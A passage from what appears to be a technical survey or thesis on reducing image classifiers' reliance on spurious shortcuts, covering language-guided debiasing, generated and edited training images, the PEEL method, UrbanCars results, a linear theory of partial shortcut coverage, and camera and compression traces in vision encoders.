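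Core and spurious directions also overlap. A cosine similarity of 0.75 between "landbird" and a land background means that projecting out the background description removes $0.75^2$, or 56%, of the class embedding's squared length. Much of this loss is probably harmless, because all descriptions of pictures share what is removed and it doesn't help tell the classes apart. But some of it may be information about the bird, and the projection cannot separate the two. Molahasani and colleagues add that a linear projection may miss more complex biases.

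Hasanebrahimi and colleagues use images to make up for what the text misses. They found that the embedding of "a photo of a waterbird" was closer to landbirds on water than to waterbirds on land, after allowing for how widely each group is spread. Their method, DAT, keeps reference images for every group and measures how far a test image lies from the dense part of each group. It lowers the image's similarity to a group's sentence when the image is far from that group's references:

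$$\tilde s_g(x)=\frac{s_g(x)}{(D_g(x)+\varepsilon)^{\lambda}}$$

Here $s_g$ is the similarity to the sentence for group $g$, $D_g$ is larger where the references are sparser, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that stabilizes the division. With ViT-L/14, DAT reached 83.3% in the worst group of Waterbirds, or 79.8% when CLIP inferred the backgrounds of the reference images. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues call this zero-shot because they train no parameters. But the method needs 56 reference images per group, as many as there are waterbirds on land in the whole training set, so it gives up much of the convenience of working from text alone.

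### Neutralizing image regions

*SegDebias* (Wu and Cai, 2025) names only the object that matters, such as "bird", and treats everything else in the picture as a possible source of bias, so it uses no text direction for the spurious attribute. One model draws a box around the bird and another traces its outline. SegDebias then adjusts the rest of the picture until CLIP scores it as equally similar to "a photo of a waterbird" and "a photo of a landbird", puts the bird back and classifies the result. The adjustment takes less than 70 milliseconds on average.

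With ViT-L/14, this raised worst-group accuracy from 45.3% to 71.6% on Waterbirds and from 72.8% to 81.6% on CelebA, compared with 68.8% and 76.1% for calibrated projection. Masking the background without adjusting it gave only 56.5% on Waterbirds. An empty background is apparently not neutral for CLIP, which may associate it with one of the classes. On two smaller encoders, the method raised worst-group accuracy by about 9 to 11 points but lowered average accuracy by 5 to 8 points.

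SegDebias doesn't need anyone to guess that the background is the problem, but like GALS, it can't separate two features that occupy the same part of an image. On CelebA, it can neutralize the face but not the length of the hair. Wu and Cai leave to future work abstract attributes and biases that involve several entangled attributes.

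## Editing and generating images from the named attributes

Reweighting can do little for a group like waterbirds on land, which has only 56 training images. Once a method has named "forest" as a spurious attribute, it can use the word to make more images of that group, either by prompting an image generator for a waterbird in a forest or by replacing the background of an existing waterbird photograph with a forest. Replacing the background is a counterfactual edit, a change to one attribute that should leave the correct label unchanged.

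New images get their labels from the prompt or the original photograph, so a mistake by the generator can give an image the wrong label. A prompt for a waterbird in a forest may produce a songbird, and an editing model may redraw a duck while replacing the lake behind it. These methods therefore need a validator, which can be a model or a person, to reject bad images.

### Generating the rare combination

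Zhao and colleagues use GPT-4 to extract keywords from captions and put them into the prompt "a photo of a {Class} in {Attribute}". Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, then generates images of the rare combinations of class and attribute. They keep the prompt short because a full caption would add other attributes, which could become new shortcuts.

A generated image $x$ enters the training set only if it matches the prompt $p$ better than the real images $X_{\text{rare}}$ of that group do on average:

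$$\cos\big(f_{\text{image}}(x),f_{\text{text}}(p)\big)>\frac{1}{|X_{\text{rare}}|}\sum_{x'\in X_{\text{rare}}}\cos\big(f_{\text{image}}(x'),f_{\text{text}}(p)\big)$$

CLIP also picks out the real images, so this step needs no human group labels. Generation continues until the attribute no longer predicts the class. On Waterbirds, one way to do this is to add 3,314 images of landbirds on water and 1,001 of waterbirds on land, which nearly doubles the training set. The last step is ordinary training on the larger set.

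Worst-group accuracy rose from 34.3% to 87.3% on Waterbirds and from 53.5% to 86.8% on CelebA. The Waterbirds baseline is unusually low, so GroupDRO with the same keywords is a fairer comparison. GroupDRO, which reweights groups instead of generating images, scored about two points higher on both datasets.

The filter is also weak at catching wrong labels. It gives one score for the whole prompt, so a landbird in a very dense forest could match "a photo of a waterbird in a forest" well enough to pass.

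### Editing the existing images

*Diversify Your Vision Datasets with Automatic Diffusion-Based Augmentation* (Dunlap, Umino and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALIA, an early editing method. ALIA captions the training images, and GPT-4 summarizes 200 of the captions into fewer than ten descriptions of settings, none of which mentions the class. For Waterbirds, these included "in a bamboo forest with a green background" and "perched on a car window". An image editor then changes the training images to match these descriptions.

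ALIA has two filters. The first uses CLIP to remove pictures that no longer look like a bird. The second uses a classifier trained on the original images and removes every edit it classifies with high confidence, because the edit probably changed very little if the classification is correct, and Dunlap and colleagues assume that it damaged the bird if the classification is wrong.

That assumption fails when the classifier relies on a shortcut. If an edit moves a waterbird into a forest without changing the bird, a classifier that relies on backgrounds will confidently label it a landbird, and the filter will discard an ideal training image. This was a risk in their experiment because every training waterbird was on water and every landbird on land. Filtering raised class-balanced accuracy from 70.2% to 71.4%, a gain smaller than the variation between runs. *DDB Diffusion Driven Balancing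 to Address Spurious Correlations* (2025) does nearly the opposite, keeping only generated images that strongly influence the ordinary classifier's predictions.

Dunlap and colleagues acknowledge that ALIA performs far worse than the best methods on Waterbirds, and suggest targeting the combinations of class and setting that are rare in the training data. They also had to rerun their experiments because of a bug in how they saved their models. In the new runs, according to the notes to their code, ordinary augmentation, such as random distortions, beat ALIA on a dataset of 200 bird species.

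### Rebalancing objects that occur together

*Visual Data Diagnosis and Debiasing with Concept Graphs* (Chakraborty, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces ConBias, which generates images of combinations of objects and classes that are rare in the dataset. ConBias uses the dataset's annotations to list the objects in each image, then counts how often each object, or set of up to four objects, appears with each class. If 300 waterbird images and 20 landbird images contain both a beach and an ocean, ConBias generates 280 more landbird images with both.

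To keep the label correct, ConBias uses a human-made mask to cut the bird out of a real photograph, then pastes it into a generated scene. A CLIP filter removes poor scenes. The pasted bird doesn't change, but the generated background might contain another bird, such as a gull on a beach.

The table shows accuracy on landbirds on water and waterbirds on land. RandAugment applies random distortions and uses no language.

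| Training images | Accuracy on the rare combinations |
|---|---|
| Original images only | 44.9% |
| With ALIA's edits | 48.2% |
| With RandAugment | 60.2% |
| With ConBias, using the same type of editor as ALIA | 60.5% |
| With ConBias, pasting in the original bird | 69.3% |

Choosing better combinations added 12.3 points to ALIA's result, and keeping the bird intact added another 8.8. But ConBias with the weaker editor only matched random distortions, so good descriptions helped little unless the images were also good.

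ConBias generates images for any object that is more common with one class, without checking whether the classifier uses that object. ALIA doesn't check what the classifier uses either. *Controlled Training Data Generation with Diffusion Models* (2024) calls ALIA "open-loop" because it doesn't refine its prompts in response to the generated images.

### The PEEL loop

PEEL, the method of Alavi, chooses its edits by the classifier's response to them. The name stands for Propose–Edit–Evaluate–Learn, and the procedure has six steps:

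1. Propose types of edit, such as replacing the background or removing a watermark.
2. Apply each type to images outside the training set, and let a validator reject edits that changed the object.
3. Measure how far each type moves the classifier's logit margin, and keep the types that move it more than irrelevant edits do.
4. Audit 50 accepted edits of each remaining type. Discard the type if more than 15% of its edits could be bad, at 95% confidence, which allows at most three bad edits in the sample.
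5. Retrain the classifier on edited copies of the training images.
6. Repeat until no new type of edit moves the margin more than the irrelevant ones.

The retraining loss for an image $x$ with label $y$ and edited copy $Tx$ is

$$\mathcal L=-\log p_\theta(y\mid Tx)+\mu\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid Tx)\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss on the edited copy. The second is a consistency loss, which is zero when the classifier gives the original and the copy the same probabilities. Suppose the classifier gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.95 for a bird on a lake and 0.60 after an edit replaces the lake with a forest. The first term is then 0.51 and the second is $0.33\mu$. Both terms fall as the classifier learns to recognize the bird in the forest.

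### Proposing edits from mistakes

The first step needs a list of possible edits, which the mistake-driven version, MD-PEEL, derives by comparing two sets of images for each class. One set contains up to 200 validation images that the classifier got wrong or was least sure about, and the other contains the 500 training images it classified correctly with the largest margins.

A vision-language model captions the images in both sets. CLIP then scores how well the nouns and adjectives from the captions match each set, and a statistical test selects the words whose scores differ. Separately, a language model summarizes the differences between samples of the captions. A larger language model combines the selected words and the summarized differences into at most 12 hypotheses per class, such as that "a forest background" is more common among the difficult waterbirds. The method keeps the eight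 hypotheses with the largest differences in CLIP score, drops any about the object itself, and turns the rest into instructions for adding or removing the attribute.

On Waterbirds, 93% of the difficult landbirds were on water, compared with none of the easy ones. This contrast is unusually strong because bird type and background are uncorrelated in the official validation set, but the comparison also worked on a version of Waterbirds where only 13% of the difficult landbirds were on water.

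MD-PEEL can also work without class labels by collecting images on which the classifier is unsure or disagrees with a second classifier. This led to the same edits as using labels in all nine runs that compared the two approaches.

### Results with exact edits

Alavi first tested PEEL on images he had assembled from separate layers, so he could change one layer exactly. One experiment used small pictures of cats and dogs with four artificial shortcuts: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each shortcut matched the label in 95% of the training images. The other experiment used birds on land or water backgrounds, some with a watermark. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

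| Method | Cats and dogs, four shortcuts | Birds, background and watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.0% | 66.5% |
| JTT, with group labels | 0.2% | 83.1% |
| GroupDRO, with group labels | 34.4% | 85.6% |
| DFR, with group labels | 43.6% | 89.6% |
| PEEL without the audit | 60.8% | 85.6% |
| PEEL | 71.3% | 98.2% |

The methods that use group labels did badly on the cats and dogs because the worst group, images in which all four shortcuts are wrong, was almost certainly empty. The expected number of such images among the 8,000 training images is $8{,}000\times0.05^4=0.05$, but editing other images can create them.

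PEEL's 71.3% is close to the roughly 73% that the network could reach from the animals alone. On ordinary test images, where the shortcuts still work, accuracy fell from 99.2% to 73.4%. For the birds, it fell only from 98.9% to 98.5%, probably because that network had already learned useful features from ImageNet.

The audit mattered because Alavi had included a harmful edit that replaced the animal with one of the other class but kept the label. In the bird images, the audit found that all 50 sampled edits of this type were bad. These were easy to catch because the audit used the known layers and every such edit was wrong. An edit that damages one bird in five would be harder to catch.

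Alavi then ran MD-PEEL on standard benchmarks. In the exact version, a language model picks from the same library of known edits used in the reliance tests. This version reached a worst-group accuracy of 93.5% on Waterbirds and 94.1% on UrbanCars, compared with 92.2% and 86.9% for the best methods with group labels in the same set-up.

The library gives MD-PEEL a large advantage in this comparison. For Waterbirds, the library cuts out the original bird and pastes it onto the same four types of scene that Sagawa and colleagues used to build the benchmark. It can therefore produce as many images of waterbirds on land as needed, and they closely resemble those in the test set. Alavi describes the experiment as a test of selecting the right edits, since the library already contains them.

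### Results with generated edits

Most photographs aren't separated into layers, so Alavi also ran MD-PEEL with image generators. A vision-language model checked whether the object was unchanged and whether the edit had been made, and two other models audited a sample.

The next table compares worst-group accuracy. Spawrious contains images of four dog breeds in different locations. During training, each breed appears mostly in one location in the one-to-one version and in two locations in the many-to-many version. ShortcutProbe retrains only the last layer and uses neither language nor group labels.

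| Benchmark | Ordinary training | ShortcutProbe | Best with group labels | MD-PEEL, exact edits | MD-PEEL, generated edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds with watermarks | 66.5% | – | 89.6% | 98.0% | 78.9% |
| Waterbirds | 74.1% | 85.6% | 92.2% | 93.5% | 80.0% |
| UrbanCars | 20.0% | 88.5% | 86.9% | 94.1% | 72.0% |
| CelebA | 44.8% | 82.4% | 89.9% | – | 42.8% |
| Spawrious, one-to-one | 55.1% | 55.1% | 80.1% | – | 73.2% |
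| Spawrious, many-to-many | 34.1% | 32.7% | 44.1% | – | 46.5% |

Generated edits outperformed ordinary training on five of the six benchmarks, but they scored 13 to 22 points below exact edits wherever both were available. ShortcutProbe also outperformed generated edits on Waterbirds, UrbanCars and CelebA, using a small fraction of the computation.

Their best result was on the many-to-many version of Spawrious, where they beat every method that used group labels. In the first run, the accepted hypotheses included a "lush, tropical background" and a "scattered background", along with two about whether the dog was running or standing. None clearly describes the locations, so varied backgrounds may help even when the description is imprecise.

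CelebA is the benchmark where the method failed, although it correctly proposed gender as the shortcut. An edit that makes a woman look like a man can easily change her hair too. In the first run, the audit flagged 11 of 33 such edits for changing the hair colour or the person, so it discarded the gender edits. The remaining edits involved beards and a sports stadium, and training on them gave 35.0%, compared with 43.5% for the same training without edits. Alavi suspects that the beard edits altered the part of the image that also shows the hair, but he did not test this. In the other two runs the audit rejected every edit, so the result was the ordinary classifier.

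### From the right words to the right images

MD-PEEL raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 19.4 points over ordinary training when it used exact edits, but by only 5.9 points when it used generated edits. Both versions correctly identified the background, so the difference comes mostly from turning the words into images.

Damage to the birds was not the cause. In Alavi's first trials, InstructPix2Pix, an editor that follows written instructions, did redraw the bird in 79% of the Waterbirds edits, and 64% of the edits that the validator accepted had an altered bird. He then protected the bird with a mask and repainted only the rest, after which just one of about 2,100 accepted edits altered the bird. But most of the accepted edits left the type of background unchanged, as the reliance tests had shown. Only 17% of the removals and 25% of the additions changed it. The classifier was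 therefore training largely on correctly labelled images with the same misleading type of background as before.

Alavi concludes that the bottleneck is the editor rather than the discovery of shortcuts, but his trials suggest that the instructions are also a problem. When he wrote instructions by hand that asked directly for the other type of background, the same repainting method succeeded in 53% of accepted edits. The discovered hypotheses were often narrower, such as a sailboat or bamboo, and adding bamboo to a land scene doesn't change the type of background. This problem didn't show up in the exact version because the language model could match "bamboo" to a complete background swap.

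The gaps on the other two benchmarks are harder to interpret. On Waterbirds with watermarks, no run with generated edits confirmed the watermark as a shortcut. One run with exact edits found it in a second round, which Alavi did not run for generated edits. Part of the 19-point gap therefore comes from failing to name the watermark. On UrbanCars, generated edits achieved 70% of the gain from exact edits. This was partly accidental, because repainting the background also covered the nearby object, which is the other shortcut.

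The editors also date from 2022, and newer ones may follow instructions more reliably. That would help with backgrounds and watermarks, but even a better editor would leave a landbird on land if the instruction were "add bamboo".

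## Shortcuts that remain when only some are named

Waterbirds contains one deliberate shortcut, so naming it leaves few others to address. Ordinary photographs can contain several, and a list of named attributes may include only some of them. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) found that reducing a classifier's reliance on one shortcut can increase its reliance on another.

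### Two shortcuts in UrbanCars

Li and colleagues built UrbanCars to measure this. Each image shows a car in the middle, a background behind it and another object to its right. The classifier has to tell urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. The urban backgrounds and objects include alleys, crosswalks and stop signs, and the country ones include forest roads and cows. In the training set, the background and the object each match the type of car 95% of the time, independently of each other.

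| Background | Object | Share of training set | Images per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| matches | matches | 90.25% | 3,610 |
| misleads | matches | 4.75% | 190 |
| matches | misleads | 4.75% | 190 |
| misleads | misleads | 0.25% | 10 |

Worst-group accuracy mostly reflects the images where both cues mislead, so it can hide a change in how much a classifier relies on each one. Li and colleagues therefore report three gaps, each equal to in-distribution accuracy (an average weighted by the shares in the table) minus accuracy on one set of images. The background gap uses images where only the background misleads, the object gap uses images where only the object misleads, and the combined gap uses images where both do.

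They then trained classifiers with group labels for both shortcuts or for only one. The table shows the gaps in percentage points for two of the four methods they tried. Subsampling discards training images until all labelled groups are equally large. A negative gap means accuracy was higher than in-distribution accuracy.

| Method | Group labels for | Background gap | Object gap | Combined gap |
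|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | neither | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| GroupDRO | both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| GroupDRO | background | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| GroupDRO | object | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Subsampling | background | −1.3 | 36.4 | 35.8 |
| Subsampling | object | 60.2 | −2.5 | 62.4 |

When only one shortcut was labeled, the gap for the other more than doubled. Balancing the backgrounds still leaves the objects matching the type of car 95% of the time, so the classifier can make up for the lost clue by relying more on the objects.

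The combined gap still shrank in all eight runs with labels for one shortcut, so the partial fix helped on images where both cues mislead. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how common each kind of image is. GroupDRO with background labels lowered accuracy from about 86% to 69% on images where only the object misleads, and these are 19 times as common in the training set as images where both cues mislead.

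Methods that infer the groups from a classifier's mistakes have a similar problem, because the mistakes change during training. After one pass through the data, an ordinary classifier's predictions matched the background in 82.6% of validation images and the object in 60.6%. After the second pass, both figures were about 71%. JTT, which gives extra weight to an early classifier's mistakes, had a background gap of 8.1 points and an object gap of 13.3 points when it used the mistakes from the first pass. When it used those from the second, the background gap was 23.3 points and the object gap was 5.3. Captioning a classifier's mistakes may likewise reveal different shortcuts at different points in training.

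### The watermark on ImageNet's cartons

Li and colleagues also found a shortcut in ImageNet that nobody had planted. Many training photographs of the class "carton" have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, giving the name of a carton factory or a contact person. None of the carton photographs in the validation set has one, and a ResNet-50 recognized only 48% of them, compared with 76% accuracy over all classes.

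Li and colleagues tested whether models use the watermark by adding a similar one to every validation image, creating ImageNet-W. The ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4% over all classes but rose by 40 points on cartons. The new watermark had different wording, so the presence of a watermark seems to matter more than its content. Zero-shot CLIP models also gained 12 to 16 points on cartons. Carton photographs in LAION, a web collection used to train some of these models, have watermarks too.

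The evidence that fixing one shortcut strengthens another is weaker on ImageNet than on UrbanCars, where the changes are much larger. In the ImageNet experiments, Li and colleagues retrained only the last layer, using images with altered backgrounds, textures or watermarks. Adding the watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 30 points after ordinary retraining, and by 36 after retraining with either altered backgrounds or altered textures. But ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the six-point difference is three images. Over all classes, the drop in accuracy from adding the watermark barely changed, from 25.4 points to 25.0 with altered backgrounds and 25.9 with altered textures.

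### Methods that address both shortcuts

Li and colleagues proposed the last layer ensemble, a method for shortcuts whose types are known. It trains a separate last layer on each kind of altered image, such as images with swapped backgrounds, and another classifier sets each layer's weight for a new image. On UrbanCars, the method reduced the three gaps to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. It needs no labels for individual images, but somebody has to name both shortcuts first.

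*MAVias*, which trains a network not to rely on the irrelevant tags of each image, achieved gaps of 4.1, 2.4 and 6.7 points without bias labels. The best earlier results it reports for methods without these labels are 8.1, 10.5 and 40.1. JTT achieved the 8.1 and the 40.1, while Debian achieved the 10.5 but had a combined gap of 69.0.

The results that Li and colleagues had already published include some lower gaps that this comparison leaves out.

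| Method | Background gap | Object gap | Combined gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIIL | 4.2 | 24.7 | 44.9 |
| Spectral decoupling | 15.0 | 3.6 | 36.1 |
| JTT | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
| Last layer ensemble, told the shortcut types | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |
| MAVias | 4.1 | 2.4 | 6.7 |

*MAVias* is therefore no better than EIIL on the background gap alone. Its advantage is that all three gaps are small at once, probably because an image's tags describe both the scene and the object. The part of the network that receives only the tags correctly classified 98.4% of the urban training cars when both cues were urban, 67.4% when only the object was misleading, 54.2% when only the background was, and none of the ten when both were. This part had learned both shortcuts, so the main network gained less from learning either.

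Knowing both shortcuts is not enough if the method weakens one more than the other. Alavi rebuilt UrbanCars and, with ordinary training, measured gaps of 8.3 points for the background, 10.1 for the object and 61.4 for the two combined. With exact edits to backgrounds and objects, MD-PEEL brought all three gaps within two points of zero. With generated edits, the gaps were 12.1, 2.8 and 22.6 points. In tests, the generated edits changed the object about 70% of the time but the background only 28% to 43% of the time. So the classifier relied much less on the object, but did worse than with ordinary training when only the background was misleading. This also happened in the experiments with labels for one shortcut.

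*GRIT* (2025) examines how to divide 256 image pairs between the two shortcuts. The images in each pair differ only in the background or only in the object. Swapping the background changes CLIP's embedding more than swapping the object does, so with equal numbers of pairs, the object accounts for only about 21% of the total squared difference in embeddings. Equalizing the two shortcuts' shares would take more object pairs than background pairs.

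### A model of partial coverage

Li and colleagues left a theory of these trade-offs to future work. *MiMu* (2025), which presents a method for reducing several shortcuts in transformers, still describes their interaction as unknown. Alavi derives an exact rule for a simplified case in which an image consists of one core feature and several shortcuts, each pointing to one of two equally common classes. The features are independent given the true class, and the classifier is a linear model fitted by logistic regression to unlimited data.

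Edits "cover" a shortcut if they set it by a coin toss, so that it carries no information about the label. In this model, training uses only edited images, and the edits randomize every covered shortcut at once.

The rule depends on the salience of each feature. If a feature agrees with the label with probability $r$, its salience is

$$s(r)=\log\frac{r}{1-r}$$

This is the feature's log-odds. Independent clues combine by adding their log-odds, which is what the trained classifier does. A covered shortcut has $r=0.5$ and therefore a salience of zero. If the core feature of an image is right, the classifier gets the image right exactly when

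$$M=s_{\text{core}}+\sum_{\text{agree}}s_j-\sum_{\text{disagree}}s_j>0$$

where the sums run over the uncovered shortcuts that agree or disagree with the label.

Suppose the core feature agrees with the label 90% of the time, a strong shortcut 95% and a weak one 80%. Their saliences are 2.20, 2.94 and 1.39. The table gives $M$ for each group, and a negative value means the classifier misclassifies that group.

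| Group | Nothing covered | Weak shortcut covered | Strong shortcut covered | Both covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both shortcuts agree | 6.53 | 5.14 | 3.58 | 2.20 |
| Only the weak one misleads | 3.76 | 5.14 | 0.81 | 2.20 |
| Only the strong one misleads | 0.64 | −0.75 | 3.58 | 2.20 |
| Both mislead | −2.13 | −0.75 | 0.81 | 2.20 |

With nothing covered, the classifier gets images right when only the strong shortcut misleads, because the core feature and the weak shortcut together outweigh it. Covering the weak shortcut removes its support and lowers $M$ for these images from +0.64 to −0.75. The worst case improves from −2.13 to −0.75, but the classifier now fails on two groups instead of one. In general, covering a shortcut that agrees with the label lowers $M$ by the shortcut's salience, so the classifier will fail on a group it previously got right if that group's $M$ was no larger than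 the salience.

Covering only the strong shortcut is enough for the model to classify every group correctly. This happens when the core feature's salience exceeds the summed salience of the uncovered shortcuts, and here 2.20 exceeds 1.39. Covering shortcuts from most to least salient reaches this point with the fewest edits. In this model, ranking shortcuts by the average change in the logit margin, which PEEL uses to test for reliance, gives the same order.

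On data like the original training set, the example's classifier is 96.7% accurate with no shortcut covered, 95.0% with only the weak one covered and 90.0% with only the strong one covered. Someone who chose between the last two by average validation accuracy would make the wrong choice, keeping the classifier with only the weak shortcut covered, which fails on two groups.

### Edits that change the label

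A validator sometimes accepts an edit that has changed the core feature, such as one that turns a landbird into a waterbird but keeps the label "landbird". If a share $\delta$ of the training images has this fault, the core feature agrees with the label less often. Its probability falls from $p$ to $p-\delta(2p-1)$. Let $R$ be the summed salience of the uncovered shortcuts and $\sigma(R)=1/(1+e^{-R})$. The core feature still outweighs them if this probability exceeds $\sigma(R)$, so the share of bad edits must stay below

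$$\delta^*=\frac{p-\sigma(R)}{2p-1}$$

In the example, covering only the strong shortcut gives an $R$ of 1.39 and a $\sigma(R)$ of 0.8, so the tolerance is $(0.9-0.8)/0.8$, or 12.5%. Covering both shortcuts raises it to 50%. Covering only the weak shortcut makes it negative, because the classifier fails even if every edit is good. A validator therefore has to be more reliable when some shortcuts remain uncovered.

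Unequal classes reduce the tolerance further, because the classifier starts out favouring the more common class. Even with every shortcut covered and a nearly perfect core feature, the tolerance is only roughly equal to the smaller class's share of the data.

When the training data contain no exceptions to a shortcut, a single bad edit can be enough to make a classifier mislabel real images. Suppose every training waterbird is on water, every landbird is on land, and the edits target a watermark but not the background. A bad edit produces an image of a landbird on water that is still labeled "waterbird". Apart from the watermark, this image looks just like a real landbird on water, so a classifier that ignores watermarks and fits the bad edit must mislabel the real image.

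Alavi simulated a case of this kind with 1,000 training examples. The classifier got every group right when there were no bad edits, but a single bad edit reduced worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps, when the classifier first fitted that edit. With a moderate penalty on large weights, the classifier tolerated up to five bad edits, and with a penalty ten times as strong, it tolerated up to 30. A single real training image that contradicts the uncovered shortcut also makes the classifier use the core feature at least slightly, although it may still get the worst group wrong.

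### How well the theory predicts trained classifiers

In simulations of the linear model with 100,000 training examples, the rule was wrong in 0.39% of 7,680 group evaluations, and all the errors were close to the boundary. The observed tolerance for bad edits was within one percentage point of the value given by the formula. These results check the mathematics with finite data but do not show that real networks behave this way.

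When Alavi edited only half of the training examples in the simulations, the covered shortcuts kept some of their influence. Only 35% of the predicted failures occurred, but in one case the tolerance for bad edits fell from 24% to 6%.

He then trained ResNet-18 networks on the pictures of cats and dogs with four artificial shortcuts, using all 16 combinations of covered shortcuts. For each combination, he measured how covering one more shortcut changed each group's accuracy. Of these 512 changes, 72.5% were statistically significant, and 97.6% of the significant ones were in the predicted direction. Accuracy fell by an average of 32.7 points when the newly covered shortcut had agreed with the label and an uncovered one pointed to the wrong label.

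The rule's one failed prediction was that covering another shortcut would make no difference in groups where all the misleading shortcuts were already covered. Accuracy in these groups fell by 8.5 points. The networks often misjudged the animal, and in those cases the remaining shortcuts had led them to the right answer. The rule does not predict this loss because it assumes that the networks judge the core feature, the animal, correctly.

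The side effects were smaller in the bird photographs with backgrounds and watermarks. Covering the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading, and covering the watermark lowered it from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was. Partial coverage was still worthwhile for the worst group, whose accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with only the background covered and to 85.8% with only the watermark covered. Covering both raised it to 98.2%.

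More shortcuts can make the losses much larger. Alavi added four more shortcuts to the cat and dog images but trained the networks to ignore only the original four. Average accuracy on groups where only the new shortcuts were misleading fell from 89.7% to 47.3%, so learning to ignore the original four did not teach the networks to ignore the others.

The theory was less accurate about bad edits. For the cats and dogs with all four shortcuts covered, worst-group accuracy fell from 73.3% to 54.7% as the share of bad edits rose to 30%, with no sharp threshold. For the birds, Alavi had predicted tolerances of 10% bad edits with only the background covered and 50% with both shortcuts covered, but both were too high. With only the background covered, 5% bad edits lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%, below the result for ordinary training. After seeing this, he added the correction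 for unequal classes, which lowers the predicted tolerances to 3% and 21% and fits the results much better.

PEEL's audit of 50 edits per type is too small to verify a tolerance of 3%. Verifying it at 95% confidence would take 99 checks with no bad edits.

### What the certificate does not bound

Alavi also provides a certificate, an upper limit on a trained classifier's error that holds with a chosen probability, for any type of network. Without the allowances for sampling error, it is

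$$\text{error}\le \text{error on ordinary images}+\max_t\frac{\Gamma_t}{1-\delta_t}$$

where $\Gamma_t$ is the share of accepted edits of type $t$ that change the prediction and $\delta_t$ is an upper limit on the share of bad edits, estimated from an audit. The certificate requires images and an audit that played no part in training the classifier or choosing the edits. For the birds, the limit was 7.8% to 8.9%, while the measured error was 1.6% to 1.8%.

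The limit applies to images like those the accepted good edits produce, and to mixtures of these with ordinary images. It does not cover shortcuts that the edits leave unchanged. For example, if no edit changes the watermark, a classifier can get a good certificate for backgrounds while relying heavily on watermarks.

The certificate also does not bound the error on groups where a shortcut always misleads. An edit that picks a new background at random gives a misleading one only about half the time, so the average accuracy over such edits can be higher than the accuracy on the misleading half.

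The certificate also doesn't cover combinations of edits. In one simulation, reversing one shortcut changed 24% of predictions and reversing another changed 19.5%. Adding these to the ordinary error of 8.5% suggests an error of 52% when both are reversed, but the actual error was 100%, because the two shortcuts together could outweigh the other features and neither could alone. Testing the background and the object separately in UrbanCars could therefore miss much of the combined gap.

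The certificate also assumes that the validator's decisions don't depend on the content of the image. This assumption fails if the validator tends to reject good edits that would fool the classifier. In simulations, the true error exceeded the limit in 98% of runs when the validator rejected 90% of these edits, but in none when it rejected half. ALIA's second filter can reject edits in this way, and so can a CLIP validator that shares the classifier's shortcuts.

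Benchmark results have a similar limit. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that the usual tests check whether a model avoids known shortcuts, but not whether it uses meaningful features instead. A classifier could close all three UrbanCars gaps by relying on a third property of the images that still matches car type in the test set.

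## Shortcuts that no description mentions

Anyone who looked at enough of ImageNet's carton photographs could have noticed the watermark, and a captioner could have reported it. Other shortcuts are harder to describe, because people can't see some of them and the models that write the descriptions mistake others for something else.

### Traces of cameras and image files

An image file carries traces of the camera that took it and the software that saved it. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) looked for these traces in 47 image encoders: 24 contrastive vision-language models such as CLIP, 11 models trained to classify labelled images, and 12 models trained on images alone.

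Ramos and colleagues saved each training image with one of six JPEG settings, which determine how much fine detail the file format discards. They then trained a linear classifier to identify the setting from the image's embedding, and did the same for three degrees of sharpening and three sizes. Such differences are often too small to see, yet some vision-language models exceeded 80% accuracy on all three tasks. Random guessing would score 17% on the JPEG settings and 33% on the other two.

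To test whether the traces affect class predictions, they classified each ImageNet test image by a vote among the ten training images with the most similar embeddings. In one condition, the training images of the correct class had the same JPEG setting as the test image and all the others had a different one. In another, this was reversed. Accuracy depended strongly on which classes matched the test image's setting, particularly for JPEG compression, followed by sharpening and resizing. When the settings were random, accuracy was only slightly lower than when they were all identical, so the traces do little harm unless they correlate with the class.

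The matched conditions are extreme because each test image needs its own altered training set. But a weaker version could easily arise if the photographs of waterbirds and landbirds came from two websites that compress images differently.

The vision-language models were the most sensitive to these traces, and the encoders trained only on images were the least. This matters for language-guided debiasing because many of its methods use CLIP to score keywords, infer groups or filter edits. If compression correlates with the class, it could affect those steps as well as the classifier.

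The image features of vision-language models also contain traces of the camera that took the photograph. A linear classifier was trained on these features to identify the camera's maker from nine options, with 95% of each photograph masked to hide its content. Its accuracy was above 20% for every model and above 30% for some, compared with 11% for guessing.

Ramos and colleagues separated the effect of the camera from that of the subject by photographing 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photograph, an encoder had to find the other photograph of the same subject among many candidates. One encoder was almost always right when the wrong candidates came from the other type of camera, but its accuracy fell below 85% when they came from the same type as the query. The encoder could thus match a photograph to a different subject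 taken with the same type of camera instead of the same subject taken with the other type. The experiment tested only image retrieval, so it doesn't show that the camera changes a predicted class.

The names of these properties are in a file's metadata, not its caption. If no website has stripped the metadata, the correlation between class and camera model is as easy to compute as the one between class and "water". Compression is also easy to edit, because software can re-save every training image at a random setting. This leaves the object intact, although some traces of the earlier compression may survive.

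Random changes of this kind can work without anyone naming the shortcut. Ramos and colleagues trained a CLIP-type model with random changes to colour and blur, which greatly reduced both the processing traces and their effect on class predictions. The camera traces weakened less consistently. Some SigLIP models had weak JPEG traces without such training, so the training can't be the only reason that traces are weak. Zheng and colleagues use random crops and flips in LBC to deal with shortcuts that captioners rarely mention, such as an object's size and orientation.

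### Finding a shortcut without knowing what to look for

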